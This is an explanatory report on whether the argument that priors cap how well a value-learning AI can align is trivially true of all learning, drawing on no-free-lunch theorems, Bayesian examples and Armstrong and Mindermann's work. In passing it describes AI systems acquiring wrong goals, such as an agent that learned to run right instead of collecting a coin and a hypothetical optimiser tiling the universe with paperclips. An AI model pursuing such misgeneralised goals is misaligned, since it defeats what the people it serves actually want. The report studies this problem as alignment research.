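# Whether the argument that priors set a ceiling on alignment is trivially true of all learning

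## What the argument says and what would make it trivial

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. Instead of specifying in full what people value, designers have a system infer it from data such as people's choices, statements and ratings of the system's answers. The encyclopedia entry *Value Learning* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" and describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values, weighted by their likelihood. Some writers on alignment make what this report calls the ceiling argument, that such a learner can end up no better than its starting assumptions, however much data it gets. Critics reply with the triviality objection, that the argument adds nothing about values because every learner depends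 on its starting assumptions, whether it learns values, grammar or the weather.

### Learning from examples

Learning from examples means generalising from cases already seen to cases not yet seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. After two bad bowls, one rule predicts a third bad one and another predicts a good one, though both rules fit the first two bowls perfectly. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well.

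AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes a case where the bias causes obvious errors. Someone records their energy level for a couple of days, connects the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines. The graph is fairly accurate between entries, and it improves as the entries get denser. But beyond the last entry the line rises or falls forever, while real energy goes up and down, and adding more entries would never fix this.

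A prior is the Bayesian form of inductive bias: the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then updates the weights,

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis),

so that each hypothesis gains or loses according to how probable it made what happened. Suppose a householder finds water on the kitchen floor and thinks a spilt glass nine times as likely as a leaking dishwasher. Suppose also that each further wet morning is three times as probable if the dishwasher leaks. After one such morning the odds against the leak fall from 9:1 to 3:1, after two they are even, and after three the leak is the favourite at 3:1. The householder began with the wrong favourite, and the data corrected it.

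If the water is actually coming through the roof, which the householder never considered, that explanation starts with a weight of zero. Updating multiplies the weight, so it stays at zero, and each wet morning only moves weight between two wrong explanations. A prior that gives the true hypothesis no weight, or misleading weight, is misspecified. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a blog essay for lay readers, applies the idea to alignment. It describes an AI that people have programmed to optimise their preferences, and whose only uncertainty is which colour of paperclip they like best. The AI plans to tile the universe with paperclips in that colour, and studying humans further would improve only its choice of colour.

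A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may find the two equally good, may be unsure which is better, or may find them good in ways that have no common measure, and behavioural data rarely distinguish these cases. The definition specifies the kind of data because a conversation with the traveller might distinguish cases that a list of bookings can't.

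A ground truth is a correct answer, independent of the learner, that someone can use to check the learner's output. If a forecaster predicts rain for Tuesday, the ground truth is whether it rained, which is known by Tuesday night.

Value learning is a hard case. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. A house-sitter who stocks the fridge based on what is already in it faces a small version of this task, since a carton of oat milk may reflect taste, an allergy, or a shop that had run out of everything else.

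### The ceiling argument in four steps

Discussions of the argument usually set practical shortages aside. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* grants the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data, up to placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life so far, to see what they do. If a ceiling remains under those terms, collecting more of the same will not raise it. In steps, the argument runs:

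1. What a learner concludes depends on its data together with its assumptions, never on the data alone.
2. Some hypotheses about what people value recommend different actions and yet fit every possible observation equally well, so no amount of data decides between them.
3. Nothing else, no later failure and no independent check, reveals which of these hypotheses is wrong.
4. Therefore the prior decides between them, and the quality of the prior limits how well aligned the learner can become.

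Step 1 is true of all learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it the valid lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats any other on unseen cases when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems. It is also true of current practice. Developers train language models partly with reward models, which are programs that learn to score answers from people's stated preferences. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) identify assumptions that a reward model needs to generalise reliably to new questions, and contrast them with the way developers commonly collect the data. But step 1 alone does not establish a ceiling, because the householder with the dishwasher also depended on a prior and still reached the truth.

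Steps 2 and 3 have to supply the part of the argument that is specific to values. The usual source for step 2 is Armstrong and Mindermann (2017). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that very different preferences can produce the same behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns preferences into behaviour. This result also widens what "prior" has to mean in step 4. In a later post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that weights on possible preferences are of little use alone, because the learner also needs a "bridging law" that connects preferences to what people do. For example, a dieter's third slice of cake is evidence that the dieter values cake only if one assumes that people's eating follows their values. The prior in the ceiling argument includes normative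 assumptions like this one, which are assumptions about what counts as valued, as a mistake or as better that observations alone do not supply.

Step 3 is the claim that value learning has no counterpart to Tuesday night's rain. Armstrong's *Is my result wrong?* gives an example in which programmers collect examples of clickbait, train a network on them and adjust it until the results look decent. The programmers rely on their own sense of what readers really want to read, both to choose the examples and to judge the results. If that sense is wrong, the test will be wrong too. Better knowledge of people would not obviously help either. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum post, calls it easy to learn the facts about people, which even a permanently misaligned system would do for its own purposes. The hard part, according to the post, is having a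 built-in procedure that picks out people's values among those facts.

Step 4 asserts a limit without specifying how high it is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues for a ceiling on different grounds, namely the gap between "is" and "ought" and the plurality of human values. It likewise cautions that a ceiling on methods that specify values does not make them useless, though the ceiling becomes critical for safety as systems approach the frontier of capability.

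### Three senses of "trivial"

Someone who calls the ceiling argument trivial may mean that it is true of every learner. The same complaint is familiar from neighbouring debates. *Counting arguments in AI safety* criticises the inference that future AI systems will probably have hostile goals because friendly goals make up only a tiny part of the space of possible goals. According to the post, how probable hostile goals are depends on which prior one applies to that space. A commenter objected that this was a "fully general argument" against probabilistic reasoning about anything novel, and that the post should then not have been about counting arguments specifically.

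Or the critic may mean that the argument is uninformative because it tells nothing new to a person who already knows that learners need an inductive bias. Whether the argument is trivial in this sense depends on the listener. In *Is my result wrong?* Armstrong describes disputes in which he says that B does not follow without assuming A, and the other person replies that A is obviously true, so B follows. He thinks that at that point they disagree only about emphasis. A reminder that B rests on A will sound empty to a person who takes A for granted, even if it is correct and other people need it.

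A third critic may mean that nobody would build, train or trust a system differently because of the argument. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) comes close to this view. It claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years earlier, and that the field has failed to re-examine worries that assumed this was impossible. If that is right, a ceiling might exist and still be well above anything people need from these systems.

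A claim can be trivial in some of the three senses and not in others. Every household has a limit on what it can spend. The statement is universal and tells no adult anything new, but a family must still find out whether its limit is above or below next month's rent. Armstrong raises a similar question about value learning in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*. He lists several general claims, including that a system's assumptions determine what values it will learn. He grants that all of them are true and says the key question is to what extent they are true. His hunch is that a few assumptions will probably be enough, "but maybe more than some optimists in this area believe", though he doesn't say how many.

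A universal fact can also have practical consequences. AISafety.info argues that since every learning process leans towards some patterns, designers should want one that leans towards human values, especially for situations far from the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) reports a prediction from Bayesian learning theory that a simpler, less accurate model will sometimes win out over an accurate but more complex one. This prediction applies to learning in general, but the paper raises the concern that the simpler substitute may be dangerous when the target is a complex system of human values.

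A theorem with a trivial proof may still lead to an informative result. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of their first theorem "trivial" and its conclusion unsurprising. They 
present a further result as surprising, which is that a preference for simple hypotheses, the standard way around no-free-lunch results, is not enough to infer preferences from behaviour. A reader who knows the older theorems could skip the first result and still learn from the second.

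The reverse combination also occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a harmless ambiguity that is specific to preferences. Multiplying every number in a reward function (the formula that scores how good each outcome is) by the same positive factor leaves the best course of action unchanged, and no observation of choices could reveal the factor. A newcomer may find this informative, but it doesn't affect which action is best, which is why step 2 covers only hypotheses that recommend different actions.

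Whether the argument is idle therefore depends partly on how much harm a small error does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a learner that slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, as one might mistake a saver's interest in money for a final goal. In the paper's canonical example, even slight confusion leads to severe misalignment. The proof covers one constructed case, so it shows how severe misalignment can be, but not how often it occurs. There are many chances for error in present alignment training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that human judgements enter every stage, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and counts biased judgement and contested values among the bottlenecks.

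### The positions and where they part

On the nothing-special view, value learning needs assumptions, like all learning, and ordinary ones, such as a preference for simple explanations, work as well for it as for other kinds of learning. One supposed difference is that there is more data about correct prediction than about what to want. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?* adds that even the importance of this difference depends on one's prior.

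On the underdetermination view, values are a special case because even a complete record of a person's behaviour fits incompatible accounts of what they want. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* responds to an objector who proposes assuming that values are simple and that behaviour serves them well. It says that we will deduce values from these assumptions, but "deduce them wrong".

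On the no-ground-truth view, values are a special case because there is no correct answer, or none that anyone can reach, to expose a mistake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the difficulty as judging a supposedly final value without a further standard to judge it by. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* accepts the premise but argues that alignment is still possible, because people manage to act acceptably without such a truth.

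Whether the argument applies to all learning depends partly on whether a learner that also has people's explanations, corrections and regrets can settle what behaviour alone leaves open, and whether other fields face gaps of the same kind and size. It also depends on whether a value can be correct at all and, if so, how an error could be discovered. Whether the argument matters in practice depends more on how much designers must put in by hand, since children, and perhaps language models, seem to learn much of what people value without anyone having written the assumptions down.

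## The case that the argument is trivial

The objection that the argument is trivial rests on the observation that learning depends on prior assumptions. Philosophers have discussed this dependence since the eighteenth century, and computer scientists since at least 1980.

### Hume, Goodman and Mitchell

David Hume asked what entitles anyone to draw conclusions from experience. Bread nourished people yesterday, but it does not follow that bread will nourish them tomorrow. It would follow if unobserved cases resembled observed ones. But the only evidence for that premise is that it has held so far, and anyone who relies on this evidence already assumes the premise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that people make such assumptions all the time, and that every scientist leans towards simple and structured explanations, knowingly or not.

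Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that anyone who assumes uniformity must also choose which uniformity to expect. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined from 2050 on. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, but that expectation does not come from the emeralds already examined. Goodman traced it to habit, since people have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue".

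Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* applied the point to computer programs. Suppose a program learns a category from examples and has no bias, so it keeps every possible rule that fits the examples. For any new case, half of those rules put it in the category and half leave it out. Removing every bias to make the program neutral would therefore leave a lookup table, which can only repeat the examples it has seen.

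### The no-free-lunch theorem on four inputs

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this observation into a theorem, which a small example can illustrate. A commuter wants to predict whether the bus will be late, which can depend only on whether it is raining and whether it is a school day, so there are four kinds of morning. Since the bus can be late or on time on each kind, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The commuter has seen three of the four kinds, and the bus was on time on all three.

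| Kind of morning | Seen so far | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry holiday | on time | on time | on time |
| Dry school day | on time | on time | on time |
| Wet holiday | on time | on time | on time |
| Wet school day | not seen | on time | late |

The three observations leave only two of the sixteen patterns, A and B, which differ only on the wet school day. A commuter who expects things to go on as before predicts "on time" and is right if A is true, while a contrary commuter predicts "late" and is right if B is true. The three mornings could have turned out in eight ways, each leaving two patterns, and any prediction for the fourth morning is right under exactly one of them. So every method of predicting gets the fourth morning right in exactly eight of the sixteen patterns.

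The same holds in larger cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of which the eater has tried. The two untried kinds could turn out in four ways, and any learner's predictions are right about both kinds in one of these, right about one kind in two, and wrong about both in one. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Taken literally, this means that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that predicts best on examples held back from training, would be no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that predicts worst.

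The calculation does not depend on the question being about buses. If the question were whether a friend would welcome a visit, given whether it is a weekday and whether she already has guests, only the table's headings would change. The objector's first point is that a result that holds for any yes/no question cannot show anything specific to questions about what people want.

The theorem is also weaker than it looks. Averaging evenly over the sixteen patterns is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each kind of morning, and three tosses don't help predict a fourth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the even average as an assumption that learning is impossible, which makes the theorem's conclusion unsurprising. They still accept the weaker conclusion that no single way of getting from data to predictions works in every possible situation. A later version of the theorem supports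 this without the even average. It shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

### Why learning works anyway

The objector's main point is that learning works in spite of all this, because the world is structured and a mild preference for simple explanations is enough to exploit much of that structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measuring structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

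Structured data are extremely rare among all possible data. If a string is chosen at random, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter can print it is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 21 bits, less than three typed letters, the chance is below one in a million. An even average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data look like noise by using trained networks to compress the labels in several collections of tables and photographs. In most of the collections, the labels shrank well below the size that random labels would need, so the researchers could reject the hypothesis of random labels with very high confidence.

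They then looked for a matching bias in the learners. Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. The researchers trained such networks on tables about subjects such as airline delays, with the columns laid out as if they were pixels. The assumption about neighbours was useless here, but the networks still predicted well, and a preference for simple solutions explained nearly all of their success. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

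Practitioners often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason for people to supply the bias themselves, by tailoring a learner to each problem by hand. In reply, Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a computer chooses among 100 million candidate models by checking each one on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the check. They agree that inductive biases deserve discussion, but conclude that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in it.

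Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that the bias can be soft. A hard bias, such as allowing only straight lines, rules out some hypotheses. A soft bias allows every hypothesis but penalises the complicated ones. Wilson's example is a curve with fifteen adjustable terms (x, x², and so on up to x¹⁵), with heavier penalties on the higher terms. The curve stays straight if the data lie on a straight line, and otherwise bends only as much as the data require. In his tests on three problems, it did as well as or better than both a rigid low-order curve and an unpenalised flexible one at every amount of data.

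Wilson also gives a formula that shows how much a poor prior costs. Let R(h) be the error that hypothesis h will make on new cases, R̂(h) its error on n training examples, and P(h) its prior weight. If errors are scored between 0 and 1 and the examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The prior enters only through the logarithm of P(h), which is divided by n. With 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the second term is about 2.4 percentage points for a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, and about 3.6 points for one with a weight of one in a billion. Making the prior weight a million times smaller therefore raises the guaranteed limit on error by about 1.2 points. With a million examples, the difference would be about a tenth of a point. An objector can fairly call a poor prior a handicap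 that shrinks with more data rather than a ceiling.

The formula gives no limit for a hypothesis with no prior weight, like the leaking roof that the householder never considered. But Rathmanner and Hutter describe a learner, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, that avoids this problem by giving some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. The leaking roof would then start as an unlikely explanation instead of an impossible one. No computer can carry out the full calculation, which Rathmanner and Hutter name as the main remaining difficulty. The proposal still matters to the objector's case because it assumes only that the world has some structure, without specifying which.

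The evidence is strong for the kinds of learning it covers, and it refutes any version of the ceiling argument that rests on the no-free-lunch theorem alone. But all of it rests on the assumption that the error on the training examples is the error that matters. That assumption holds for a network that learns to predict flight delays, because its examples are the actual delays. A value learner may be trained on a proxy, such as which answers a tired rater approved, and the formula then limits only its error in predicting approval.

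### A ceiling in every textbook

None of these results solves Hume's problem of induction. Trusting simplicity because simple explanations have worked before is the circular reasoning he described. Objectors can accept this, since the circularity affects physics and medicine as much as ethics. Goodman responded that people justify rules of inference by checking them against the inferences they already accept, and that response is also available in all three subjects.

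Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a way to justify learning methods without circular reasoning. They separate a general learning method from the model it is given, which is the set of hypotheses it may choose from. One common method picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set is not too complex and there are enough examples, this hypothesis is guaranteed to very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best one in the set. So there is reason to use cross-validation rather than its opposite, whatever the subject, even though nobody has shown that the set contains a good hypothesis. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this justification as relative to the model, with no absolute justification for any model.

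This guarantee already contains a ceiling, which is the performance of the best hypothesis in the set. Someone who allows only straight lines will get at most the best straight line, however many points they collect. Introductory machine learning courses teach this limit and its remedy, which is to enlarge the set and penalise complexity. If the ceiling argument is only that a value learner can do no better than the best hypothesis it can consider, then the objector is right that it repeats a textbook result.

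A dispute in the philosophy of science shows what more the argument would need. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) asked whether machine learning algorithms could be free of values even in principle. Her argument starts from underdetermination, the fact that data never single out one general conclusion. Algorithms therefore need further assumptions, such as a preference for simplicity. She argues that people choose these assumptions partly for social and political reasons, which can't be cleanly separated from purely scientific ones. Johnson is asking about the values of the engineers who design a learner, whereas the ceiling argument is about the values the learner is supposed to learn. But both arguments start from a gap between data and conclusions that exists in all learning, and both end with a claim about values.

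Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, replies that the gap between data and conclusion does not by itself show that values are involved, because the assumption that fills it may simply be a belief about the subject. Suppose a chemist sees one sample of a salt form a certain type of crystal and concludes that all samples of that salt will. The chemist goes beyond the data by assuming that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, which is a claim about chemistry and not a political value. The lack of any ultimate justification for such assumptions does not show that values are involved either. If Hume was right, social and political values cannot provide that justification, since doing so would solve his problem of induction.

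The paper also discusses Ravit Dotan (2021), who argued for a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg thinks the theorem makes no essential difference to Dotan's argument, since it only states the underdetermination more exactly. This point is useful in the alignment debate, where people sometimes cite the theorem as if its mathematics added support for a conclusion about values.

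Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson in practice that algorithms are not value-free, because designers also choose assumptions for convenience, for speed of computation, or to suit the data at hand. An early system for reading handwritten digits learned from postcodes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and somebody had to judge that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough. He had to look at particular designs to find such choices. He also sets aside as trivial from the start the sense of "value-laden" in which values influenced some earlier decision, because this is true of all science. A defender of the ceiling argument could likewise grant the universal claim at once, then identify the specific assumption that makes learning values different from learning digits.

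### Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would establish something plainly false. One reader made this complaint to Armstrong about no-free-lunch results in value learning. The reader wrote that there are also no-free-lunch theorems "proving" that intelligence is impossible, since no algorithm can do well in every conceivable environment. Yet people are intelligent. The mistake is to assume an arbitrary environment, and the reader suggested that the argument about values rests on the same mistake. This reader also proposed assuming that values are simple and that behaviour serves them well.

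When Armstrong replied that the inferred values would be wrong, the reader partly agreed, now claiming that they would be wrong but strongly correlated with the right ones. Such a system might fill the world with drugged brains in vats, which is closer to what people want than a world full of paperclips. The reader could still hold that assumptions make learning possible, but had given up the suggestion that mild assumptions make the result good enough.

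Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in the same way to counting arguments that AI will probably have hostile goals. They argue that if bad goals were probable merely because they are numerous, neural networks should also fail on all new data, because most functions that fit any training set do badly on other data. Networks generalise well, so the functions that fit the training set cannot all be equally likely.

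In a later exchange about their reply, a defender of counting arguments said that one can weight the possibilities, and claimed that under any reasonable weighting the unwanted generalisations still far outweigh the wanted ones. Someone asked in response why this does not rule out image recognition, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training, and gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet one can be very confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

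The same person cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would still have fitted those rounds, but the system learned the intended one.

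Both sides can cite this experiment. It shows that a learner can settle on the right goal even when many wrong goals fit the data, which is what the objector needs. But the correction came from researchers who knew that the coin was the goal, saw the system run past it, and chose new rounds in which running right no longer guaranteed collecting the coin. The objection that the argument proves too much therefore works against arguments that rest on the number of hypotheses that fit the data, but not against one that gives a reason why, for values, nobody could notice the mistake or construct the rounds that would correct it. The second and third steps of the ceiling argument are meant to give such a reason.

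### Rivelli's ethical no-free-lunch principle

Luca Rivelli's "ethical no-free-lunch principle", presented at IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), is a good test for the objection because it builds openly on the general no-free-lunch theorem. According to the principle, a machine cannot get its ethics from data alone, since people must add ethical choices before or after the learning. Rivelli gives three arguments for this and considers each sufficient on its own. The first is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The second is the theorem itself, which he takes to prove that people must give a learner its biases. The third is that abstract norms are difficult to apply to concrete situations, and he thinks the people affected have to be involved in applying them.

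The second support is the one the triviality objection threatens, and it is weak as Rivelli presents it. He cites Wolpert and Macready's theorem about optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, rather than Wolpert's theorem about learning from examples. More seriously, neither theorem is about people. Both imply that a successful method must suit its problem, whether a designer, an automatic search or evolution made it suitable. Goldblum and colleagues would add that a general preference for simplicity already suits a wide range of problems.

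Rivelli's best illustration is a hospital program that sorts patients into high and low risk. Suppose it raises an alarm only when the estimated risk is at least 80%. This saves money on needless treatment but misses more patients whose illness is early and subtle. The designers may think of the 80% as a technical setting, but it determines who gets care. The example convincingly shows that a learner's settings can have moral consequences. But as Rivelli acknowledges, it is not about a machine that learns ethics. The program learns about illness, and the ethics enters through what the hospital does with the estimate. An objector can say that a smoke alarm's settings have moral consequences in the same way.

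The principle is also very easy to satisfy. Rivelli counts it as "trivially verified" if designers write the ethical rules themselves, and also as confirmed if they choose which ethical texts the machine reads, or if people supervise the machine or take part in its training. Every realistic design involves people somewhere, so the principle does not distinguish one design from another.

Rivelli asks whether the principle is useless, but the objection he considers is that hardly anyone is trying to build a purely data-driven ethics and that early attempts have already shown their limits. He replies that, given how disruptive AI may become, it is wise to analyse the limits of an approach before anyone relies on it. This is a reasonable defence of studying an unlikely design, but it doesn't address the charge of triviality. His advice that developers document and justify the ethical assumptions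 they build in does more to answer that charge, because a reminder that all learners have biases can be useful if it leads a hospital to write down why it chose 80%.

### What the objector must still grant

Even if all learning depends on priors, that dependence can matter far more in some cases than in others. By Wilson's formula, making the prior a million times worse raises the limit on error by 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 examples and by about 12 points with 100. A system that predicts what people like for breakfast has plenty of examples to learn from, but one that must work out what a particular patient would want at the end of life may have only a few remarks to go on and no second chance.

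The objector's own sources treat the matter as one of degree. Goldblum and colleagues write that how much no-free-lunch results matter in practice depends on which problems arise in the world and how well a learner's bias fits them. They distinguish these results from failures on cases unlike the training data, a central worry in alignment that their argument does not cover. Their measurements concern images, tables and number sequences, with labels the researchers could take as given. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a mild preference for simplicity does not work as well for values, because some badly wrong accounts of what a person wants are about as simple as the right one.

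## When more data correct a wrong prior and when they cannot

A prior can be wrong because it gives the truth too little weight, because it leaves the truth out, or because it alone must decide between hypotheses that no data could distinguish. The first two problems affect every learner, and statisticians know how to address both. The first reply to the triviality objection, the underdetermination view, is that values have the third problem, because no data could distinguish between competing hypotheses about them.

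A person who chooses between cake and salad in the same canteen every day can illustrate all three faults. They pick cake 90% of the time, and each day's choice is independent of the last.

### Too little weight on the truth

Suppose a learner has to estimate the chance that this person picks cake, and its designers expect people to eat mostly salad. A Beta(1,9) prior expresses that expectation. It spreads weight over every chance between 0 and 1, and it has the same effect as having already watched the person pick cake once and salad nine times. Its mean is 0.10. If the person then picks cake k times in n lunches, the new estimate is

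(1 + k) / (10 + n).

After 100 lunches with 90 cakes, the estimate is 91/110, or 0.83. After 10,000 lunches with 9,000 cakes, it is 0.90. The ten imaginary lunches still count, but the real ones now outnumber them a thousand to one.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this kind of recovery is very general. If the true value is identifiable, a Bayesian learner's weights converge on it with probability one. This holds for every possible true value except, perhaps, a set of values whose total prior weight is zero.

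In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two learners initially agree on which events have zero probability, their predictions about everything still to come will almost surely converge. For example, a learner with the opposite prior, Beta(9,1), would put the chance of cake at 0.90 after 100 lunches, when the first learner is at 0.83. After 10,000 lunches both are at 0.90. The theorem covers only predictions, so the two learners could agree on every future lunch and still disagree about why the person eats cake.

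### The truth left out

Now suppose the designers are so sure of people's good habits that they allow the chance of cake to be at most 0.5. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where such a learner ends up. Its weight gathers on the permitted hypothesis that is closest to the truth, where the distance between a hypothesis q and the true chance of 0.9 is

0.9 ln(0.9/q) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − q)).

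This distance shrinks as q rises towards 0.9, so the closest permitted value is 0.5. A learner that starts with equal weight on every value from 0 to 0.5 reaches 0.494 after 100 lunches and 0.4999 after 10,000. More data make it more confident but never move it past 0.5.

But this mistake can be detected. If the chance of cake were 0.5, 90 or more cakes in 100 lunches would happen less than once in 10^16 attempts. Anyone who compares the learner's predictions with the person's tray can see that something is wrong and raise the limit. Machine learning courses already teach this kind of ceiling.

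### Accounts that no choice can separate

Suppose instead that the learner already knows the chance of cake is 0.9 and has to work out what the person wants. It considers three accounts:

- The person likes cake and chooses well, with a slip one day in ten.
- The person likes salad and chooses perversely, taking the dish they like less nine days in ten.
- The person wants nothing in particular and acts by habit.

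All three accounts give cake a probability of 0.9 every day, so each lunch multiplies their weights by the same number. If the learner starts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, it will still have them after ten thousand lunches.

A short formula covers all such cases. Let a be the chance of cake and b what the person wants. If the data depend on a and not on b once a is fixed, then p(data | a, b) = p(data | a), and Bayes' rule gives

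p(b | a, data) = p(data | a, b) × p(b | a) / p(data | a) = p(b | a).

For any given chance of cake, the learner's beliefs about wants stay exactly as it assumed at the start. The data can still have an indirect effect, since a learner that was unsure of the chance of cake might put more weight on "likes cake" after seeing a lot of it eaten. But the size and direction of that shift come from p(b | a), which is part of the prior.

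The table compares the three learners, assuming that the person picks cake at exactly 90% of the lunches in each row.

| Lunches seen | Estimated chance of cake, Beta(1,9) prior | Estimated chance of cake, limit of 0.5 | Weight on "likes cake, chooses well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |

Doob's theorem doesn't help with the last column, because what the person wants is not identifiable from these data. No prediction fails either, so the designers get no warning. One learner could be certain that the person likes cake and another that they like salad, yet both would forecast lunch equally well and disagree only when asked to order the person's food.

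Hardly anyone would take "likes salad, chooses perversely" seriously, but the lunches are no evidence against it. Any reason to reject it must come from somewhere else. An obvious candidate is that the perverse account is needlessly complicated.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann set out to show that complexity is not the problem with such accounts. They assume the learner already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing from further observation. The learner has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p. A pair is compatible with the policy if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

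The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Even complete knowledge of what someone does therefore rules out no reward function.

To find out whether a preference for simple hypotheses helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and look at pairs that are easy to build from the policy alone:

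- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything (the person acts by habit);
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else (the person wants exactly what they do);
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with those rewards made negative (the person hates everything they do).

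Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above need only the policy and a few lines of code, which makes them about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Similarly, if a sensible pair (p, R) fits the policy, then so does a pair with the reward reversed and a planner that aims for the lowest score, and describing this second pair takes little more than two extra minus signs.

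They also argue that the sensible pair is much more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify where and how badly a person goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair needs numbers for all such effects. Those numbers depend on somebody's judgement of what is rational, which differs between cultures, between individuals, and within one person over time.

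This part of the case is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and they admit that the sensible pair could be the shortest of all in a contrived one. Even small differences in complexity matter, because under the usual weighting each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight. If the minus signs added ten bits, the reversed pair would start at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against. But if the sensible pair needs a thousand bits of detail about human error that "acts by habit" does without, its starting odds are 2^1000 to 1 against.

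Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple even if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately would fail, because each degenerate pair has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three examples, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs would still pass by spreading their complexity between planner and reward.

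### What a wrong split costs

A learner that cannot identify the reward might try to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how much hedging can achieve. Regret is the difference between the best score available and the score the learner gets. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

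Suppose a machine orders the food in the canteen, and each of the two dishes is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The machine's regret is highest, at 2, when it serves a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Even if the machine can predict all the person's choices, when it has no information about their reward its safest plan is to toss a coin, which still leaves an average regret of 1 in the worst case.

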